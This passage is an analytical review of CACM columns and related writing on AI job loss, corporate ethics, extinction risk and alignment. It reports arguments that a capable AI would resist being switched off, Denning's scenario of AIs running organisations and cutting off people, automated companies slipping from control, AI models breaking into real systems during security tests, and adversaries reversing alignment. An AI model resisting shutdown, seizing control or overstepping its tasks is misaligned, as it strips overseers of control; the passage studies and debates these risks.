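Vardi worried about what would happen if AI did work. In *The moral imperative of artificial intelligence*, Vardi (2016) wrote about driverless cars two months after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol at Go. Some economists had thought driving would be hard to automate because drivers cannot state all the rules they follow, so programmers cannot write them down. Vardi saw AlphaGo as a way around this barrier, since it had learned something like intuition by playing against itself. Parnas started from a similar fact, that people who can read letters cannot explain how they do it, but concluded that programmers should stop imitating people.

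According to Vardi, car accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year, and human error caused more than 90% of the accidents, so automated driving might save over a million lives a year. But close to 10% of American jobs involved operating a vehicle, and Vardi expected most of those jobs to disappear. He concluded that computing professionals still had a moral imperative to develop and deploy the technology, and also to acknowledge the harm and work with social scientists on ways to reduce it.

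The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter, recommended a $69,000 grant for Vardi to hold a meeting in Washington on AI and work, and counted this as AI safety research. *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the institute, cited a 2013 study that found 47% of American workers were in jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Dubhashi and Lappin, who were skeptical about superintelligence, gave a similar figure of up to half of all jobs. A job at high risk is one that machines might become able to do, and whether an employer then replaces the worker depends on costs, laws and customers.

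Kumar reported Vardi's more careful argument that new technology has usually created jobs as well as destroying them, but may not create enough, or create them fast enough, for people whose skills have lost their value. Many displaced factory workers who had earned $25 an hour with benefits either took service jobs at $12 an hour without benefits or stopped working. Vardi also worried that AI might eventually leave most people unemployed.

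Critics thought such forecasts alarmist, although Vardi also used the word, in a grant proposal that promised a more informed discussion than the "typically-alarmist" accounts in the media. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Vardi recalled someone objecting after a talk on automation that such talks would be bad for funding. That gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, but has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, had a better argument against "dire warnings" on social media that AI would make software engineering obsolete. They replied that the discipline includes design, deployment and practical use as well as coding, and that it had absorbed radical new ideas from AI before. Meyer added that people had predicted the end of programmers with COBOL in the 1960s and with several other tools since. Meyer estimated that coding is only 10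 to 20% of the cost of a professional project, so even free code would save no more than that. All three were discussing programmers and did not address Vardi's concern about truck drivers.

By late 2026, nothing close to half of all jobs had been lost. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but most driving jobs still exist. The evidence on smaller effects is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such loss. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined Danish surveys with official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. Both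 studies may be right, because a loss among beginners might not show up in an average across all ages.

Vardi had also feared that the economy would grow while workers' incomes fell behind. Workers' share of American national income has declined since about 2000, but the decline began long before today's AI systems, so it is weak evidence about AI. The 2013 study's two decades run until 2033, which leaves time for larger job losses. So far, the evidence supports Vardi's concern about who gains and who loses more than the forecasts that half of all jobs would be lost.

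Alignment would not prevent job losses, because an AI system that did exactly what its owner intended would probably replace workers sooner than an unreliable one. Writers who warn about jobs therefore take very capable AI more seriously than those who warn about reliability, but they assume that people will stay in control of the machines.

### The conduct of companies and their employees

Vardi's columns on ethics are mostly about the companies that own the technology, and his view of the remedy changed. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (January 2019), he denied that the field's main problem was a lack of ethics. He was writing a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used millions of people's Facebook data for political purposes without their consent. Vardi compared the situation with the early history of the car, arguing that safer vehicles and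 roads, licenses and drunk-driving laws had reduced the rate of deaths, not ethics training for drivers. Collecting personal data to sell advertisements was legal and very profitable, so he thought companies could not be expected to stop because of ethical qualms. He argued that if society objected, it should pass laws.

In March 2022, Vardi's *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior* called AI the basic technology of this advertising business, because machine learning matches users with advertisements. Vardi considered machine bias a serious issue, but thought the larger problem was that powerful corporations used AI to support an arguably unethical business model. The issue had become pressing when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google later fired Mitchell too. An ACM conference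 on fairness then suspended Google's sponsorship, but Vardi saw almost no other serious discussion of such corporate relationships within ACM, even though Google financially supports its highest prize, the $1 million Turing Award.

The angriest column was Vardi's *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, published in January 2024. It cited Amnesty International's accusation that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar whom the army massacred in 2017. Vardi also noted that the suicide rate among American children aged 10 to 14 had nearly tripled between 2007, when Apple released the iPhone, and 2017. "Coincidence?" he asked. The dates alone don't show that phones caused the deaths. Facebook's internal documents are stronger evidence of harm, because in them employees acknowledged that the company made body image issues worse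 for one in three teenage girls.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objected that newspapers and broadcasters had spread hatred and misinformation just as efficiently before social media, and that computing had only ended the corporate and state monopoly. This is a fair reply to the claim that the harms are new, but it is less convincing about Myanmar, where Amnesty complained that the company's software selected what to promote.

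In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, at the end of 2024, Vardi withdrew his 2019 verdict. He still wanted laws but now thought that employees also had to ask themselves whether it was ethical to work for Big Tech. His own answer was "It depends." He gave the example of Uber, where many employees stayed even though they knew that the company was evading regulations and ignoring safety.

In *Communications of the ACM Asks*, a Slashdot discussion that theodp started, many of the anonymous readers were unimpressed by the column. Some thought its comparison with tobacco companies was absurd. One, who had written a free driver for a wireless chip, assumed that people had used it both to kill and to save lives, and concluded that a programmer could only try to do his best. Another said that people who need food and housing cannot choose an ethical employer. A reader answered that this hardly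 applies to engineers who earn several times the usual wage and could easily find other work. That seems right for the employees Vardi had in mind, though it leaves open whether one person's resignation would change anything. Another reader thought a union with the power to strike would do more.

Recommendation systems connect these columns with AI alignment. Facebook's software was designed to hold users' attention, and an internal document described the spread of harmful posts as "an unfortunate side effect". That resembles the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, but the company profited from the attention and, by its own account, knew about the harm, so aligning the software better with the company's wishes might have changed little. Laws, whistleblowers and resignations make sense as remedies because people could change the software or turn it off. The columns don't discuss a system so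 capable that its makers could do neither. Vardi took that possibility seriously elsewhere, signing the extinction statement in 2023 and writing a column on AI risk in 2024.

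## Extinction risk and alignment research in the magazine since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within six months, BLOG@CACM was carrying urgent warnings about AI from Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who had long criticized neural networks as unreliable and thought language models were a poor route to AGI. Communications of the ACM's list of his posts, all reprinted from or related to his personal newsletter, includes "What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?" and a post about systems that "pose a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". The two posts are consistent if the danger of a system depends more on how widely people use it than on how capable it is.

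In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus reported the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Hinton feared that false pictures and text would flood the internet and that bad actors would misuse AI. He also thought future systems might threaten humanity, because they often learn unexpected behavior from their data. Marcus wrote "I agree with every word", although the two disagree about most technical questions. Hinton believes that neural networks understand the world and Marcus does not, and Marcus supposed that Hinton expected AGI sooner than he did.

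Marcus had also signed the "pause letter" of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had reservations about its details but defended it as a call for research on trustworthy and reliable AI. He proposed an International Agency for AI, a neutral nonprofit backed by governments, large companies and universities, to look for technical and political ways of keeping AI safe. Marcus thought Hinton had arrived at much the same idea. But Hinton had told the *New York Times* that nobody should scale the technology up further until scientists understood whether they could control it. That was a much stricter demand, because an agency could do years of useful research while companies went on building larger models.

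The post cites Marcus's earlier essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, in which he explains why someone who doubts that AGI is near should still worry. He called the immediate danger "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to everything else. He argued that access matters more than intelligence, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Dietterich and Horvitz had made a similar point about weapons and financial markets in 2015. Marcus added that terrorists might use language models to help start a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than COVID-19. He had no idea how likely this was, except that the chance was not 0%.

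The trouble with this argument is that people give more access to systems they have learned to rely on. More reliable AI would do less damage through stupid mistakes, but people would also put it in charge of more. Its reliability on ordinary tasks would not show that anyone could control a much more capable successor. Marcus saw part of this problem, calling today's language models a "dress rehearsal" for future machines that might be harder to control.

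### Vardi looks for the word "risk"

Vardi discussed AI risk in his July 2024 Communications of the ACM column, *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?* He wrote that AGI had always seemed beyond the horizon but suddenly did not seem so far off, and he cited a survey of thousands of AI researchers as evidence that they were worried.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Wording also made a large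 difference elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how likely extinction is.

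Vardi acknowledged that the survey had met with criticism but maintained that nobody could ignore its main message. He quoted none of its extinction figures. He observed that extinction often dominates discussions of AI risk, then turned to the respondents' other worries, such as false information, authoritarian control and inequality. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority.

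To see whether the field was acting on this, Vardi searched the 2024 call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, for the word "risk". He found it in a warning that submissions that broke the rules "risk being removed without consideration". This is a crude test, because a search for one word misses work that people describe as safety or alignment. Vardi admitted that NeurIPS has a code of ethics and sends some papers to an ethics review, and said he did not mean to single it out.

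Vardi's larger complaint was that nobody could speak for the field. He argued that the risks of AI, like climate change, call for collective action, but that AI researchers are too fragmented to agree on any. ACM's special interest group on AI sponsors no major AI conference or journal, and the general feeling was that ACM had let itself "lose" AI many years ago. AAAI runs one large conference, a separate society runs another, and attempts to bring the two together have failed. A foundation independent of both runs NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023. Vardi saw an even deeper division between universities and companies. Company researchers have far more data and computing power, and their employers mostly pursue profit.

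Vardi asked a professional society to convene a discussion, and he also wanted the field to take up the work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that dissolved in 2013. His own account of the companies gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough, since a professional society cannot make a company act on conclusions that would cost it money.

Two readers replied on the website, and neither mentioned extinction. One objected to Vardi's remark that AI had overpromised and underdelivered "for decades", arguing that it still did. This reader pointed out that Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza had fooled people in the 1960s, and said that imitating a conversation was still far easier than having one. The reader called the new programs "Imitation Intelligence" and trusted them no more than people, who also talk nonsense. The other, Norberto Patrignani, who teaches computer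 ethics in Turin and had belonged to the dissolved group, offered to help restart it.

### What Vardi meant by signing

In 2026 Vardi discussed the extinction statement with Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a show about extinction risk from AI. In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Shapira asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity by 2050. Vardi at first declined to give a number, then accepted Shapira's suggestion of "less than one percent" and remarked that all such figures come out of thin air. He put the chance that humanity is "screwed" at about 50%. By "screwed" he meant mass unemployment among white-collar workers, political resentment like that of blue-collar workers before them, and a generation that never learns to think hard because a machine always does it for them.

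"Less than one percent" covers a very wide range of risks. Vardi compared extinction with the risk of dying on a drive from Houston to Austin, which people ignore and which he guessed was one in a million. He said he would not make the trip if the risk were 1%. But a 0.5% risk of extinction is also less than 1%, and with about eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of 40 million lives. Anyone who accepted that estimate would have good reason to make preventing extinction a priority, while someone who put the risk at one in a million might reasonably work on other problems.

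When asked why he had signed, Vardi said that signing a statement did not mean agreeing with everything in it. He objected that profit steers AI, governments do not regulate it, and users waive the companies' liability by clicking through contracts. He wanted society to have some control over the technology, and extinction was not his main reason for signing.

This is an awkward defence, because extinction is the whole subject of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. A newer version of the page is titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The center hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and anyone who counts signatures for that purpose will wrongly include Vardi's. Eric Horvitz also signed, which is easier to reconcile with the 2015 Viewpoint and its call for research on loss of control.

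Shapira, who puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 50%, divided the dispute into whether AI could defeat humanity and whether it would. Vardi conceded much of the first point. He regards the brain as a machine and could think of nothing people do that a machine could not do in principle. He would bet against AI surpassing people by 2030, but not against it doing so by 2050. But he doubted that AI would want anything. He argued that an AI agent books a flight because somebody tells it to, and said he had seen no agent with desires of its own.

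Shapira asked for a test on which AI does badly because it lacks this kind of agency. Vardi offered none and replied that philosophers have trouble finding a test for consciousness. That doesn't answer the objection, because a machine that performs as well as a conscious being would be just as dangerous without consciousness. An AI also doesn't need human desires to do harm. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, they were pursuing the task their testers had set.

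Shapira then proposed a scenario in which the motive came from a person, a hacker who gains control of data centers full of AI geniuses and orders them to kill everyone. Vardi answered that people would build protections, as they had for nuclear weapons with treaties and launch systems that need two operators. Shapira pointed out that this was a reason to think nobody would build such a vulnerable system, but that it did not settle whether humanity could survive one. Vardi's comparison has some merit, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But he had signed the statement because society has no say over AI, and it is hard to believe that and also be confident that society will install the protections in time.

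Vardi had always pictured AI deciding to destroy humanity, but during the conversation he came to find it more plausible that people would put AI in control of nuclear forces and lose control during a crisis. Bundy had described a very similar danger in his 2017 Viewpoint. Vardi still feared people more than machines, and he most feared large corporations, which he called superintelligences that maximize profit instead of paper clips.

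Estimates from people who work on alignment can be much higher. Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen's own view was closer to Vardi's, that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another.

### Alignment as a subject for the magazine

In March 2025 CACM ran *The AI alignment paradox*, an opinion article by Robert West of EPFL and Roland Aydin of Hamburg University of Technology. West and Aydin (2025) argued that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to turn the model toward opposite values.

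*The AI Alignment Paradox* starts from the idea that nobody can know what is good without knowing what is bad. Developers often define good behavior as the absence of bad behavior, so alignment training teaches a model to distinguish the two more sharply. Once the model represents that difference clearly, and separately from everything else it has learned, an adversary may be able to reverse it and leave the model's other abilities intact. The paper ends by asking more researchers to formalize the paradox, investigate it and look for ways to reduce it.

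West and Aydin claimed only that better alignment "may" make a model easier for adversaries to misalign. They gave examples but did not measure how much easier it becomes as alignment improves. A badly aligned model is hardly safer, since it misbehaves without an adversary's help. The argument better supports the narrower conclusion that developers who release a well-aligned model still need other defences against deliberate misuse.

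The paradox also depends on an adversary, unlike the classic extinction argument. West and Aydin mention neither extinction nor superintelligence. They present alignment as a matter of what chatbots say and who can corrupt them, which is probably the version most CACM readers would recognize from using chatbots themselves.

The article shows that the editors thought alignment would interest computer scientists in general, but that its authors did not expect those readers to know the field. They explained alignment from scratch, using a definition from Wikipedia, although Dietterich and Horvitz had described the problem in the same magazine ten years earlier. Neither author is affiliated with a company or nonprofit that specializes in alignment, and Aydin's university lists him under a group that applies machine learning to materials design. West and Aydin (2024) had posted the article in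 May of the previous year, describing it as a perspective.

Peter Denning, who had warned against trusting neural networks in 2018, came closer to the extinction argument. His *Three AI Futures* (2025) grants that it is easy to imagine a superintelligence that exterminates people, but Denning considered the singularity unlikely. Kurzweil's forecast of the singularity assumes that language models can develop into AGI, that whenever one technology stops improving exponentially another will take over, and that intelligence is computable. Denning thought the last assumption was the most serious problem, because nobody knows how to represent common sense or practical skill in a form that a computer can process. Economists once said much the same about driving, and machine learning might get around this difficulty too.

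Denning was disturbed by the prospect of an "automation singularity", which would not require AGI. He borrowed a hierarchy from the writer S.M. Sohn, in which AI first assists employees, then takes over their roles, then runs whole companies and finally governments. Sohn expects this to bring abundance, but Denning expected uncaring machines to subjugate people. He predicted that AIs in charge of large organizations would set their own goals and cut off people who did not comply. Safety researchers tell similar stories. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recommends one called the "Production Web" to readers who find the paper-clip machine too cartoonish. In that story, automated companies slip out of human control.

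Denning did not explain how a business system would come to set its own goals, which an alignment researcher would want to know. He ended with a list of 15 practices that increase the risk, including hype, copyright disputes, surveillance of workers, biased training data and leaks of company secrets. All of them are near-term harms or causes of such harms, and the list omits systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, even though the scenario depends on one.

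Denning's other columns are mostly about trust. They include "Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted?" and "The Smallness of Large Language Models". In June 2025 he asked the question again in "In Large Language Models We Trust?" According to a summary in the reading list *AI* for UCSB's CS156, his answer was "Not likely", and he thought artificial neural networks were a much better option. Language models are neural networks, so he presumably meant smaller ones with a definite job. If so, he now considered the kind of program he had distrusted in 2018 to be the more trustworthy option.

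### Complaints from both sides

Writers on AI disagree about whether extinction risk gets too much or too little attention compared with present harms. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* (2024), a *Scientific American* article, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI already does real damage through wrongful arrests, surveillance and fake pornography. They accused corporate laboratories of directing regulators toward imaginary dangers instead. They were criticizing these companies and the research they publish, not CACM.

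The complaint was common among AI researchers by then. In a discussion published by AIhub (2023), one participant thought many people in the field considered existential threats far away and a distraction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023) made a milder argument, that work on disinformation, mass surveillance and military misuse would also reduce the longer-term danger. Some writers still hold the stronger view. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, autumn 2026), Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

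In 2024, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, answered the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. He does not name CACM either. He discusses the quarrel between the AI ethics camp, which focuses on present harms, and the AI safety camp, which focuses mostly on existential risk. He had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention, but he found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

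Whether extinction talk takes attention away from present harms is an empirical question. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for AI risk, more for one subject means less for the other. But alarm about extinction might also make people take AI risk in general more seriously, including present harms. Häggström cites two preliminary studies. One, by Erich Grunewald, found that attention and resources for AI ethics increased substantially in the months after the open letters of spring 2023, though other events could explain that. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for work on ethical problems. Neither study settles the matter, but critics who are certain that extinction talk is a distraction have even less evidence for their view.

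Häggström thought the more important question was whether the risk is real. If it is a ghost story, as one AI ethicist called it, money spent on it is wasted. He argued that machines vastly more capable than people are possible and may not be far off, and repeated the usual argument that such a machine would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, with few exceptions. This argument also answers Vardi's point about desires, though Häggström conceded that it is not a proof. He also wanted people to stop using the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts thought the decisive moment might come within ten years. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), he went further and called for restraint on AI development itself.

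Häggström complained that AI ethicists who dismiss extinction risk rarely give reasons, and he speculated about psychological causes, such as the habit of opening a talk with a joke about the *Terminator* films. The complaint would be partly unfair to CACM, because Bundy, and Dubhashi and Lappin, gave detailed reasons in 2017, even if events have since made some of them outdated. The complaint fits the later columns better. Vardi's 2024 column mentions extinction in half a sentence and does not argue that it is unlikely, and he gave his reasons only when Shapira pressed him.

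Marcus had rejected the idea that the two camps must compete in 2023. He wrote in the essay on AGI risk that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, yet nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. Häggström reached a similar conclusion, quoting the blogger Scott Alexander's appeal to both camps to join forces because AI companies do not know how to control their AIs. The appeal is persuasive for chatbots that insult people or reveal dangerous information, since their makers would like to prevent both. It is less persuasive for surveillance, because a company with perfect control over its AI could still use it to watch its workers, and Hanna and Bender's complaint would remain.
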